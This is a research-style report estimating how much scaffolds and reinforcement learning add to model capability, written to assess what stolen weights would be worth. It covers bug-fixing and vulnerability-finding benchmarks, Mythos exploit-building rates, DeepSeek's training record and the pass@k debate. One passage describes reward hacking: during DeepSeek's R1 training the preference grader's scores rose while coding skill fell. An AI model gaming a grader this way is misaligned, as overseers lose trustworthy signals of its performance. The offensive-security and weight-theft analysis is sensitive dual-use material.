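In a common test of software agents, the agent gets a real project's code and a description of a bug, and has to fix the bug. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey, reports that GPT-4o, a 2024 model, scored from 23.2% to 38.8% depending on the scaffold. Scores for Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 range only from 73.2% to 77.6%, and some of that gap is due to the difference between the two models.

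Even scaffolds that solve similar numbers of problems can solve different ones. *ReCreate* (2026) compared five scaffolds on 300 bugs, all using GPT-4o. The best scaffold fixed 147 bugs, but 184 were fixed by at least one scaffold and only 52 by all five. Someone who holds the weights can try every scaffold, so 184 is more relevant than 147, although repeated runs of the best scaffold would probably have fixed some of the other 37.

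In *Beyond the Model*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined whether stronger models gain less from fuller scaffolds. They first compared public results for three such scaffolds with those for mini-SWE-agent, which gives the model little more than a command line. A stronger model leaves fewer failures to correct, which explains part of any decline in gains, so the table also shows each gain as a share of the bugs that the model failed to fix in mini-SWE-agent.

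| Scaffold | Gain with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Gain with Claude 4 Sonnet |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenHands | 13.6 points (29% of failures) | 5.5 points (16%) |
| SWE-agent | 9.6 points (20%) | 4.1 points (12%) |
| "Tools" | 10.4 points (22%) | 7.5 points (21%) |

The first two scaffolds clearly helped the newer model less. The third removed almost the same share of failures from both.

Hu and colleagues then tested ten Qwen and DeepSeek models on 300 harder bugs, using both mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode, a full-featured open-source scaffold. OpenCode's advantage fell from 6 points with the weakest Qwen model to 2.7 with the strongest. Among the DeepSeek models, it barely helped the weakest, helped the middle ones more, and gave the strongest, V4-Pro, only 0.6 points, or two more bugs fixed. An elaborate scaffold adds little when a model is too weak to make use of it or strong enough to fix most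 of the same bugs without it.

METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) points the same way for longer jobs. METR normally runs its task-length tests with general-purpose scaffolds of its own. Sceptics suspected that this undersold the models, so METR tried Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex, which Anthropic and OpenAI had optimised for their own models. Claude Code beat METR's simple loop in 50.7% of statistical resamples, which is a coin toss, and Codex beat METR's scaffold in 14.5%. Neither difference was significant. Quadrupling Claude Code's token budget hardly changed its result, though METR thinks that small changes to the prompts might have helped. (GPT-5 in Codex sometimes finished by offering further help to a user who did not exist.)

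The pattern reverses on more open-ended work. In ProgramBench, an agent can run an existing program but cannot see its code, and must write a whole program from scratch that behaves like it. Hu and colleagues found that weaker models did not benefit more from OpenCode here, while the strongest gained a lot. Qwen3.7-Max rose from 42.9 to 51.7, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which had gained 0.6 points at fixing bugs, rose from 45.1 to 52.5.

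They also built a small scaffold piece by piece to find out what helps. For Qwen3.7-Max, dedicated tools for reading and editing files added 4.6 points and specialised helper agents added 5.9. Automatically compressing the agent's history lowered the score by 4.9, probably because this removed details it needed later. With everything combined, the small scaffold scored 50.3, within 1.5 points of OpenCode. In one task, the agent probed the original program 133 times in mini-SWE-agent and passed 25% of the hidden tests, while in the new scaffold it made 43 better-chosen probes and passed 68%.

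These models ran without extended reasoning and with a limit of 300 steps instead of the usual 1,000, so a bare scaffold might catch up in longer runs. Hu and colleagues suggest that the results also differ between the tests because developers have trained models heavily on bug-fixing, so the models no longer need a scaffold's guidance for it. If that is right, scaffolds add most on tasks that the developer has given the model little training in, which could include dangerous tasks that the developer deliberately left out.

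Newer scaffolds are not necessarily better. *Dont blame the llm* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that one fixed model scored between 23% and 39% across 35 successive releases of a coding scaffold, with no significant upward trend. With only 50 tasks, luck may explain much of that spread, but the result does not support the idea that scaffolds alone bring steady gains.

Scaffolds affect cost as well as scores. In 2026 Gundlach, Brown and colleagues analysed public results for 18 models on a range of agent tests. In the most extreme cases, moving a model from a general scaffold to a specialised one made it about 100 times cheaper to run at the same accuracy. They estimate that two years of ordinary efficiency progress would bring a similar saving. Some models did worse with specialised scaffolds. These scaffolds may also fit their tests too closely to help elsewhere, and the comparison depends heavily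 on which general scaffold is the baseline.

The largest spread between scaffolds comes from security work. In *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here’s how they compare to Mythos* (2026), Semgrep, a company that sells code-scanning software, ran OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in three scaffolds on four codebases. The codebases contained 144 confirmed flaws of one type, which exposes records to people who should not see them. The share of flaws found varied by a factor of 6.5 across the scaffolds, more than it did between any two models in the comparison. The best result in any scaffold was 72.2%, against 38.2% for the best model with only a standard prompt. One of the three scaffolds is Semgrep's own product, designed for this kind of search, so the test shows what a specialist can add and probably overstates what an ordinary user would add.

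### Was it Mythos or the system around it?

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers, and restricted access to the model. The flaws it showcased included a 17-year-old one in the FreeBSD operating system, which Mythos had also exploited, and a subtler, 27-year-old one in OpenBSD. The set-up was simple. Anthropic ran Mythos in Claude Code, gave it a program's source code, asked it in effect to find a security flaw, and let it experiment.

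In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort argued that such results do not require such a model. Fort founded AISLE, a company whose AI system finds and repairs flaws. AISLE showed the function containing each flaw to eight small or cheap models, most of them open-weight, and asked a single question without giving them tools. All eight found the FreeBSD flaw, including one that uses 3.6 billion parameters at a time and costs 11 cents per million tokens. On the OpenBSD flaw, which takes careful reasoning about very large numbers, one model worked out the full problem and another worked out most of it.

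Fort concludes that "the system, not the model" is hard to copy in this field. On this view, finding flaws involves a chain of separate jobs: scanning a large codebase, spotting a flaw in a given piece of code, checking that it is real and repairing it. A good scaffold narrows the search, so a test that supplies the right function imitates what the model would be given in practice. Cheap models can then read the whole codebase, which may find more flaws than using an expensive model that has to guess where to look.

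Two days later AISLE added a test that weakens this case. A reader had noticed that one of the small models still reported a flaw after FreeBSD's developers had fixed it. AISLE gave the corrected function to six of the models, three times each. Only one recognised it as safe every time, and three raised a false alarm every time. All six had found the original flaw in every run, but that is weaker evidence of skill when a model also reports flaws in safe code. An operating system has so many functions that a scaffold that asked such models about each one would bury the real flaws in false alarms. Fort takes this as further evidence that the system matters, because it has to filter out the false alarms. But the filtering is difficult, and AISLE's test didn't show that small models can do it.

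Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) tested the narrowing directly. It gave five models first the whole file containing each flaw and then only the relevant function, with a simple request to find the vulnerability. Each test was run eight times. The table shows how many of the eight runs gave the right flaw, at least in part, as the main finding for each of the three leading private models.

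| Model | FreeBSD, whole file | FreeBSD, function only | OpenBSD, whole file | OpenBSD, function only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2 | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 |

Semgrep presents this as a rebuttal of AISLE, because recognising a flaw when shown the relevant code is far easier than discovering it. Only one of the 48 function-only runs met Semgrep's standard for a complete diagnosis. But the table also supports part of Fort's argument. With the same weights, Opus 4.6 went from no successes to eight out of eight on both flaws only because someone had shown it where to look.

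With strong public models, a scaffold can sometimes choose where to look without knowing the answer. Vidoc Security's *We reproduced Anthropic's Mythos findings with public models* describes runs of GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 in OpenCode, using a standard procedure that reviews code in chunks. Both models found the FreeBSD flaw in all three runs. Opus 4.6 also found the OpenBSD flaw in all three, while GPT-5.4 never did, and both got only partway on two other showcased flaws. AISLE later rediscovered the FreeBSD flaw with a scaffold and cheap models. A professional penetration tester points out in *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated* that AISLE made no such claim about the OpenBSD flaw.

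The choice of model seems to matter much more for exploiting a flaw than for finding one. AISLE asked its models to reason about an attack but not to build one. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 the same 50 known flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine, with five attempts at each. Mythos produced a working exploit in 181 of the 250 attempts and Opus 4.6 in two, according to Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked*. The attempts started from known crashes, with some of the browser's defences switched off, and Anthropic ran the test itself. But the penetration tester reports a similar gap on another benchmark, of 41 flaws in the engine that powers Chrome, where Mythos took full control in 16 to 18 cases and GPT-5.5 in one or two.

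In Semgrep's later test of 144 flaws, however, Mythos found only 13.9%. Of the 16 other models, 14 found more, and the open-weight GLM 5.2 did slightly better than Mythos. But Semgrep could run Mythos only inside an Anthropic product that looks for many types of flaw at once, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored even lower than Mythos in the least suitable of its three scaffolds, so the result may reflect the product more than the weights.

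AISLE, Semgrep, Vidoc and Anthropic all have a commercial stake in this question, so their measurements deserve more trust than their marketing claims. For finding ordinary flaws, a good scaffold can make up for much of the difference between models, which makes stolen weights less valuable to an attacker who could download an open model instead. In exploit building, however, Mythos succeeded at a task that Opus 4.6 could hardly do under identical conditions. A thief with Mythos's weights could also run them in OpenCode or any other public scaffold, and so benefit from both the stronger model and the scaffold.

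## How far has reinforcement learning raised a single base model?

Unlike tools and scaffolds, reinforcement learning changes a model's weights, and a developer can start again from the same base whenever it has a better method. The Chinese company DeepSeek has published an unusually full record of how much this can improve a model. In December 2024 it released V3, an open-weight model, and spent the following year turning V3's base into stronger models.

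### How a model learns from checkable tasks

A task is checkable if software can determine whether an answer is right, for example by comparing a number with the known solution or by running a program against tests. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes training V3's base model on such tasks without first fine-tuning it on examples of good answers. The training produced a model called R1-Zero. Each training step went as follows.

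1. The software drew 32 questions, and the model wrote 16 answers to each, reasoning before it answered. The answers differed because a model picks each token partly at random.
2. A program gave each answer one reward for being correct and another, with equal weight, for keeping to the required format.
3. The software compared each reward with the others for the same question. If r is an answer's reward, m the average of the 16 rewards and s their standard deviation, the answer's advantage is A = (r − m) / s.
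4. The software adjusted the weights so that the tokens in answers with a positive advantage became more probable and those in answers with a negative advantage less so. One limit caps how much a single update can gain by changing an answer's probability. Another penalises the model for drifting far from an earlier copy.

Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are right, and the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Each right answer then has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If only one answer is right, its advantage is 3.87, so training reinforces a rare success more strongly. If all 16 are right or all are wrong, every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from the question. Developers therefore need tasks that the model solves sometimes but not always.

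DeepSeek ran 10,400 of these steps, or about 5.3 million answers. R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024, a mathematics contest for strong American high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. On the hardest problems in another collection, it rose from about 55% to 90%. The model's answers also became much longer, and it began to check its work and try alternatives. It is disputed whether the training created this skill or brought out one the base model already had, but the resulting model's score is the same either way.

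### Why this training used to be cheap

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) states that V3's own post-training took 5,000 of the 2.788 million GPU-hours used to train it, or 0.2%. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that most language models used to take 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training.

Post-training took little compute partly because it consisted largely of fine-tuning on a million or so examples, compared with trillions of tokens in pre-training. Developers also used reinforcement learning, but the grader was often a second model trained to predict which answers people prefer. If this kind of training runs for long, the model learns to give answers that the grader scores highly but people dislike. DeepSeek ran into this problem with R1, the finished reasoning model that followed R1-Zero. In one run, the grader's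 rewards kept rising while the model got worse at programming contests. DeepSeek therefore used preference rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final stage.

An automatic check of a mathematical answer is much harder to fool, so developers can keep training for thousands of steps and make good use of far more compute. R1-Zero took 101,000 GPU-hours. R1 as a whole took 147,000, about 5.5% as many as V3's pre-training. DeepSeek prices those 147,000 hours at $294,000, excluding salaries and earlier experiments on a smaller model. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports that the post-training budget for V3.2, released in December 2025, was more than 10% of the pre-training cost.

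The leading American companies probably went further, since DeepSeek names low spending on post-training as one reason open models trailed theirs. Epoch AI cites an estimate that developers could scale up this kind of training tenfold every four months. At that rate, a budget that starts at 1% of the pre-training budget would overtake it within a year, so Epoch AI did not expect the growth to continue for much more than a year.

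### The descendants of DeepSeek's V3

The table gives DeepSeek's own percentage scores for V3 and four later models. AIME 2025 is the next year's edition of the mathematics contest. LiveCodeBench consists of programming-contest problems, and SWE-bench Verified tests bug fixing in real software projects.

| Model | Released | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench | SWE-bench Verified |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
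| V3 | December 2024 | 39.2 | – | 36.2 | 42.0 |
| R1 | January 2025 | 79.8 | 70 | 65.9 | 49.2 |
| R1-0528 | May 2025 | 91.4 | 87.5 | 73.3 | 44.6 |
| V3.1 | August 2025 | 93.1 | 88.4 | 74.8 | 66.0 |
| V3.2 | December 2025 | – | 93.1 | 83.3 | 73.1 |

Some of these scores are not strictly comparable. DeepSeek tested different models on slightly different ranges of LiveCodeBench problems. On SWE-bench, it tested V3 and R1 with a simpler scaffold than it used for the later models, which may be why R1-0528 seems worse than R1. Differences of a point or two on AIME mean little, because each edition has only 30 questions.

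For R1, AIME 2025 is the best benchmark for ruling out memorised answers. DeepSeek released R1 before the contest took place in February 2025, so its 70% score cannot come from having seen the questions, though later models may have seen them.

DeepSeek's models improved first at mathematics and later at agent work, which matches what DeepSeek trained them for. It did little reinforcement learning on software engineering for R1 because checking each attempt took too long, and R1 was only modestly better than V3 at fixing bugs. For V3.2, DeepSeek built 24,667 coding tasks from real projects and about 50,000 web search tasks. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online, R1-0528 scored 8.9% and V3.2 scored 51.4%, though R1-0528 had to follow a fixed search procedure.

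Skills can also carry over to unfamiliar tasks if the training is varied enough. DeepSeek had a model invent 1,827 small environments, such as a travel database with its own search tools, and kept only tasks that the model solved at least once in 100 attempts. Reinforcement learning on these tasks alone raised scores on three outside tests of tool use, while training only on code and search did not.

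Reinforcement learning has done less for factual knowledge. R1 correctly answered 30.1% of the questions on a test of little-known facts, up from 24.9% for V3. DeepSeek concedes that V3.2 still has less world knowledge than leading private models because it had less total training. A search tool can make up for much of this. According to DeepSeek's model card, V3.1 scored 93.4% on the same test with search.

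### How much of the gain is reinforcement learning?

R1-Zero is the clearest case for mathematics, because reinforcement learning was the only training it had after the base model. It scored 77.9% on AIME 2024, against 79.8% for R1, which also had several rounds of fine-tuning. The fine-tuning mattered more outside mathematics. R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning and often failed to follow formatting instructions, and it scored 12.2% on one code-editing test, against 53.3% for R1.

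V3's score of 39.2% is also higher than the model would have scored without reinforcement learning, because DeepSeek had already distilled reasoning from an early R1 model into V3 during post-training. The jump from V3 to R1 therefore understates what reinforcement learning contributed.

According to NVIDIA, which hosts the model, R1-0528 starts from the same V3 base, and its gains came from more compute and better algorithms in post-training. Part of the improvement comes from longer reasoning. VentureBeat's *DeepSeek R1-0528 arrives in powerful open source challenge to OpenAI o3* reports that the model used an average of 23,000 tokens per question on AIME 2025.

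V3.1 is a less clean comparison because DeepSeek first trained the base on another 839 billion tokens, many from long documents. This added about 6% to the 14.8 trillion tokens in V3's pre-training. Math scores hardly changed from R1-0528, while bug-fixing scores rose by 21 points. DeepSeek credits post-training for the improved tool use, but it published no experiment that separates the effect of post-training from that of the extra text.

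DeepSeek did run something close to such an experiment for V3.2. It took the base of V3.1-Terminus, a revision of V3.1, and trained it on another 946 billion tokens while switching it to a form of attention (the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier text) that needs less compute. It then repeated V3.1-Terminus's post-training as closely as it could and released the result in September 2025 as V3.2-Exp. The final V3.2 has the same architecture but had much more post-training. In the table, the difference between the first and second columns of scores therefore shows the effect of changing the base, and the difference between the second and third mainly shows the effect of post-training. HMMT is another mathematics contest.

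| Test | V3.1-Terminus | V3.2-Exp | V3.2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AIME 2025 | 88.4 | 89.3 | 93.1 |
| HMMT 2025 | 86.1 | 83.6 | 92.5 |
| LiveCodeBench | 74.9 | 74.1 | 83.3 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 68.4 | 67.8 | 73.1 |

Changing the base model made almost no difference to the scores, as DeepSeek intended, while post-training raised all of them. The extra text may have raised scores by about as much as the less compute-intensive attention lowered them.

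To post-train V3.2, DeepSeek first trained a separate specialist model for each of six fields, including mathematics, programming and search, all from the same base. It then fine-tuned a single model on the specialists' answers and trained it further with reinforcement learning. This brought the model almost to the specialists' level in every field. Because the specialists supplied the answers, DeepSeek did not need a stronger outside model for the fine-tuning.

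### What a copy of V3's base would have been worth

DeepSeek openly released the weights of V3's base model in December 2024, so anyone who downloaded them was in the same position as a thief who had copied a private model. The base model could solve about one AIME problem in six. Within a month, DeepSeek had used reinforcement learning to train it to solve almost four in five, and had published the method. This training, which produced R1-Zero, cost $202,000 at DeepSeek's price of $2 per GPU-hour.

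Getting from there to something like V3.2 would have taken more compute. The two rounds of extra pre-training total about 1.8 trillion tokens, or roughly 320,000 GPU-hours at V3's original rate. Post-training at a tenth of V3's pre-training compute would add at least another 270,000. Together that is about 590,000 GPU-hours, or $1.2 million, compared with $5.6 million for V3's original training. This is a rough minimum, because long documents take more compute per token and the estimate excludes failed experiments and the work of building tasks. A thief would also have needed DeepSeek's know-how, some of which did not exist when V3 came out.

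Further training could also raise V3's base above the level of these models. DeepSeek reported that V3.2 was still improving as the company spent more on reinforcement learning. It trained a variant, Speciale, only on reasoning tasks and with a weaker penalty for long answers, and Speciale scored 96% on AIME 2025. Speciale also reached the gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, with additional software that had it check and revise its proofs. DeepSeek has since moved on to its V4 series, so public results for V3's descendants largely stop a year after the base was released, though the base remains available for further training.

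The gains from reinforcement learning are largest where software can check the result. This makes the theft of models with hacking skills more worrying, because a program can test whether an exploit works as easily as whether a bug is fixed. It is less clear how much reinforcement learning would help a thief use a model for persuasion or laboratory work, where checking results may require people or physical experiments.

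### OpenAI's models and the case of GPT-4.5

OpenAI publishes much less about how its models are related. In Anthropic's comparison, described earlier, the base models of GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have losses within 0.002 of one another, as one would expect if the three shared a base. This does not prove that they did, because two separately trained models can have the same loss. If they did, a thief who copied GPT-4o's base when GPT-4o came out in May 2024 would have had the starting point for o3, which came out 11 months later and scored 22 points higher on Anthropic's capability index.

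Epoch AI argues that OpenAI very likely trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, a larger model released about six months earlier. Each whole-number generation of GPT had previously taken about 100 times as much compute as the last. Epoch AI suggests that OpenAI focused on post-training a smaller model because additional compute brought larger gains there. The comparison is inferred from outside estimates and covers only the final training runs. OpenAI's total spending on research computing probably rose, because developing the new methods took many experiments.

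OpenAI could in principle have given GPT-4.5 the same reasoning training. Epoch AI thinks it lacked the time, because experiments on a larger model are slower and more expensive, good training tasks take months to build, and Anthropic was ahead in coding. GPT-4.5 therefore probably never received the training that would have made it most capable. If reasoning training had raised its score on Anthropic's index by 22 points, the gap between GPT-4o and o3, GPT-4.5 would have scored 10 points above o3 instead of below it. Nobody has published such an experiment, and the gains from a larger model and from reasoning training may overlap, but a thief with GPT-4.5's weights and enough time would not have had to keep to OpenAI's release schedule.

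Epoch AI also predicted that OpenAI would return to larger training runs once it had learned to scale post-training. The losses of OpenAI's base models have fallen steeply since GPT-5.3, which fits that prediction, although better pre-training methods could have the same effect without more compute.

### How much pre-training is it worth?

Epoch AI estimates that the first reasoning methods let a developer reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training compute, a compute-equivalent gain of about 10. In its illustration, a developer that had spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training could match the result with $20 million on pre-training and the same $2 million on post-training. Epoch AI warns that the figure is rough, rests on limited data and varies with the test. The estimate dates from September 2025, and developers have since put more compute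 into reasoning training, so the gain may well be larger now.

A gain of 10 is within the range that Davidson and colleagues found for much cheaper additions in 2023. But it is an average across many kinds of task, and the gains differ widely between them. For example, R1-Zero's fivefold rise on AIME and R1's small improvement at fixing bugs came from the same base model within weeks of each other.

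Estimates of how much recent progress comes from post-training are also rough. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, attributed most of the improvement in Claude 3.6 and 3.7 to post-training, in an interview quoted in Interconnects' *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training*. The closest to a numerical estimate is Ivanov's figure of 52% for open-weight models, which may also include gains from better mid-training data.

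This division matters to a thief because better post-training can improve the stolen base, while better pre-training produces new weights that the thief doesn't have. If Ivanov's figure applied to a stolen base, and the thief could obtain each new post-training recipe, the highest score the base could reach on Epoch AI's index would rise by about 7 points a year, compared with 13 for the best new open-weight models.

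## Does reinforcement learning create abilities or bring them out?

DeepSeek-V3's base model solved about one AIME problem in six. R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained from that model using only reinforcement learning, solved almost four in five. The base model may have already been able to solve most of these problems but rarely did so on any given try, in which case training made correct solutions more common. Training may instead have taught it to solve problems it could not have solved before.

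Whether reinforcement learning creates abilities or brings them out affects how much a stolen base model is worth. If the base model already has an ability, a thief only needs a way to draw it out, which could be as simple as asking many times and keeping the right answer. If the training creates the ability, the thief has to repeat that training or steal a later checkpoint, so the base model is worth much less.

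Interconnects favours the view that reinforcement learning brings out abilities the base model already has. It compares the base model to the chassis and engine of a Formula 1 car, which teams keep all season while they gain speed from better aerodynamics. It also points out that reinforcement learning on a few thousand mathematics problems can beat fine-tuning on millions of worked examples. A few thousand problems seems too few to teach a model mathematics, although the model makes many attempts at each one.

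### Counting the best of many attempts

To test whether an ability is already present, researchers give the base model many tries. The measure they use, pass@k, is the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, then for that problem

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Researchers don't know p, so they draw n attempts, where n is at least k, and count the correct ones, c. The estimate is 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. This is the chance that k attempts picked at random from the n include a correct one.

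In a hypothetical test of 100 problems, a base model has a 10% chance per attempt of solving each of the first 60, a 2% chance for each of the next 10, and no chance for the remaining 30. Reinforcement learning raises the success rate on the first 60 problems to 50%, but the trained model can no longer solve the next 10.

| Attempts per problem | Base model | Trained model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 6.2% | 30.0% |
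| 10 | 40.9% | 59.9% |
| 26 | 60.2% | 60.0% |
| 256 | 69.9% | 60.0% |

On a single attempt, the trained model solves almost five times as many problems as the base model, but with 26 or more attempts the base model solves more. Training in this example created no new abilities, but raised the success rate on problems the base model already solved relatively often, while the trained model stopped solving those the base model solved only rarely.

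### The evidence that the base could already do it

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning on six mathematics tests, three programming tests and two tests of problems with pictures. Most were Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, and one was a Llama model with 8 billion. Each model made 128 attempts per problem on some tests and 1,024 on others. The trained models solved more problems when given one attempt, but the base models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics test, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 percentage points ahead at 128 attempts.

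They also trained a 7-billion-parameter model themselves and tested it on 821 competition problems at several points in the run.

| Model | pass@1 | pass@256 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Base | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| After 150 training steps | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| After 300 steps | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| After 450 steps | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Training can make a model lose solutions because it rewards only those that appear in the model's attempts. With eight attempts per problem, as in this run, a solution that the model finds once in a hundred tries won't appear in any of them 92% of the time. Training then reinforces whatever else succeeded, which makes the rare solution even less likely.

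One base model solved 23 of the 30 AIME problems from 2024 at least once. After reinforcement learning, it solved 19, all of them among those 23. *The Invisible Leash?* (2025), which compared successes question by question, also found more questions that were solved only before training than questions that were solved only after it.

Reinforcement learning does not always cause this loss. When Yue and colleagues compared six algorithms on the 821 problems, models trained with three of them scored higher than the base model at 256 attempts, though by no more than 0.6 points. The more robust finding is that training enabled the model to solve very few problems that it could not solve before.

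This should not reassure a developer guarding a base model. If the base model's ceiling is 69%, a run that scores 28% on one attempt has brought out less than half of what the base can do. Someone with a better method could raise that score much further without creating any new ability.

Developers now use pass@k to judge their own base models. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports that the metric works well for two recent open base models with 35 and 120 billion parameters, which can solve difficult tasks, if only rarely, without worked examples in the prompt.

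### Could the base just be guessing?

AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random would have a 64% chance of getting a problem right at least once in 1,024 attempts. A high pass@1,024 on AIME is therefore weak evidence that a model can solve the problems, unless someone also checks its reasoning.

Yue and colleagues checked some of the reasoning by hand. For 24 of 25 school-level problems that the base model had solved in fewer than 5% of attempts, they found at least one valid line of reasoning. For AIME, they first removed problems that the model could sometimes answer without any reasoning. Among the hardest of the rest, the base model had valid reasoning for five of the six they could judge, and the trained model for four of six. These samples are very small. The curves for the programming tests behaved the same way, and they are better evidence because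 a program can hardly pass a full set of tests by luck.

Guessing also cannot explain the result in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026). The paper examined 29 school-level problems that a small model got right after training but had got wrong before it when always choosing the most probable token. With ordinary sampling, the model before training got 23.5% of single attempts right and solved all 29 within 64 attempts.

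### Longer training and different tasks

Researchers at NVIDIA reached the opposite conclusion in *ProRL* (2025). *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) summarises their claim as being that prolonged reinforcement learning lets a model solve some problems that the base model does not solve even with extensive sampling. On this view, Yue and colleagues stopped training too early. Their 450 steps come to about 460,000 answers, while R1-Zero's training used 5.3 million.

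*BroRL* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up to ProRL, reports that ProRL's 1.5-billion-parameter model stopped improving after about 3,000 training steps. Its scores rose again when the researchers increased the number of attempts per problem from 16 to 512. If a model solves a problem once in a thousand tries, 16 attempts include a success only 1.6% of the time, but 512 attempts do so 40% of the time, so training has a correct solution to reinforce much more often. Liu and colleagues conclude that some apparent limits of reinforcement learning come from too little exploration. However, the higher scores do not show that the model can solve problems it could not solve before, since solving the same problems more reliably would also raise them.

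In October 2026 Yang, an independent researcher, re-tested the second version of ProRL's model and 19 other released models, comparing each with the model it was trained from. *What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) splits each gain into three parts: finishing the answer within the token limit, being right more reliably once finished, and solving problems that the starting model got wrong in all eight tries. The third part, after subtracting cases that went the other way, never exceeded 2.1 percentage points on any of four mathematics and physics test sets. Yang examined 144 physics problems that only the trained model had solved, and just five held up as real advances. In most of the other cases, the starting model also found the answer when given more attempts.

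When answers were limited to the length used in its training, ProRL's model improved in physics only because it finished more of them within the limit. It may still be a partial exception. Yang does not count a problem as newly solved if the starting model left some attempts at it unfinished. If those problems counted, ProRL's gain in newly solved problems would be 6.7 points, and none of the other 15 models Yang rechecked this way would gain more than 2. ProRL also accounted for two of the five real advances in physics. Across the recipes, however, how long a model was trained hardly predicted how many new problems it could solve.

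Yang's study can't settle whether reinforcement learning creates abilities in true base models, because all 20 starting models had already learned to reason at length through distillation or similar training. Reinforcement learning may therefore have had less to add. Yang also tested only mathematics and physics, while ProRL's training included logic puzzles and other tasks.

The choice of training tasks may matter more than the number of steps. Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, trained small language models on artificial tasks that combine simple operations. Some checkpoints could perform each operation reliably but never produced a complete solution, and reinforcement learning failed to teach them to combine the operations. After a modest amount of training on combined examples, the models succeeded occasionally, and reinforcement learning then brought large gains. *Weak-to-Strong Elicitation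 via Mismatched Wrong Drafts* (2026) kept a standard algorithm but changed the content of the training prompts, which improved pass@k even at large k on the 2025 and 2026 AIME contests. The 2024 contest gave a different result, and the experiment covered only one model.

These results fit what the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes as the current consensus. On this view, reinforcement learning mostly makes a model more reliable at what it can already do, but it may unlock new behaviour on tasks at the edge of the model's ability.

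### Better answers without any training

If reinforcement learning only makes a model's best answers more common, better sampling should have the same effect. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, tried to show this with power sampling. Power sampling raises the probability of each complete answer to the fourth power, then rescales the results to add up to one. If a model gives one answer a probability of 40% and two others 30% each, power sampling would pick the first 61% of the time.

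Nobody can list every possible answer, so Karan and Du approximate this step by step:

1. The model writes a block of 192 tokens.
2. The software picks a random point in the text so far, and the model rewrites everything after it.
3. The software compares the probabilities of the two versions and keeps one, favouring the more probable text but sometimes accepting the other.
4. After ten such rewrites, the model adds the next block, and the process repeats until the answer is complete.

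The method needs no training and nobody to check the answers. The table compares its scores on a 7-billion-parameter model with those of low-temperature sampling, a standard setting that favours probable tokens at each step and uses no extra compute.

| Method | Mathematics (MATH500) | Short programs (HumanEval) | Science (GPQA) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base, ordinary sampling | 49.6% | 32.9% | 27.8% |
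| Base, low temperature | 69.0% | 51.2% | 35.3% |
| Base, power sampling | 74.8% | 57.3% | 38.9% |
| After reinforcement learning | 78.5% | 53.7% | 39.9% |

Power sampling nearly matched reinforcement learning in mathematics, the subject used for training, and beat it at programming, which was not part of the training. But low temperature alone gave most of the gain over ordinary sampling. Power sampling also used 8.84 times as many tokens as writing each answer once, for answers that averaged only 679 tokens. Its total token use grows with the square of the answer's length, so with the same settings, an answer ten times as long would take about 88 times as many tokens as writing it once, and modern reasoning is often longer than that.

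The result held up poorly on harder problems. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, repeated the method on three newer base models. It recovered only 18% to 27% of the gain from reinforcement learning on MATH-500 and gave no consistent gain on AIME. Part of the difference comes from Zhang and colleagues' use of a baseline with a fairly low temperature. With a low-temperature baseline, Karan and Du's mathematics result also shrinks, from 87% of the gain to 61%.

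Zhang and colleagues then asked where the rest of the gain comes from. They had a 4-billion-parameter base model answer 120 AIME problems, but used the trained model's token wherever the two models disagreed about the most probable next token. This replaced only about 4% of the tokens and recovered 90.5% of the gain. Making the base model begin with "Alright", as the trained model does, recovered 35%. Forcing it to write "Wait" at fixed points, to imitate the trained model's self-checking, made it perform much worse.

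So the base model already had most of what it needed and lacked only a few good decisions. Those decisions aren't easy to supply, because finding them required running the trained model at every step, which a thief who has only the base model can't do. The thief could still get the same coverage by trying many times, since at 256 attempts the base and trained models each solved about 61% of the problems.

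### Long agent tasks

Repeated attempts work much less well on long jobs, where small differences in skill per step compound. If any mistake ruins a 100-step job, a base model that gets each step right 80% of the time would finish about one attempt in five billion, while a trained model that gets each step right 99% of the time would finish 37% of attempts. The base model can do every step, but a thief who can only rerun the whole job could not afford enough attempts to complete it, so for that thief training has in effect created the ability.

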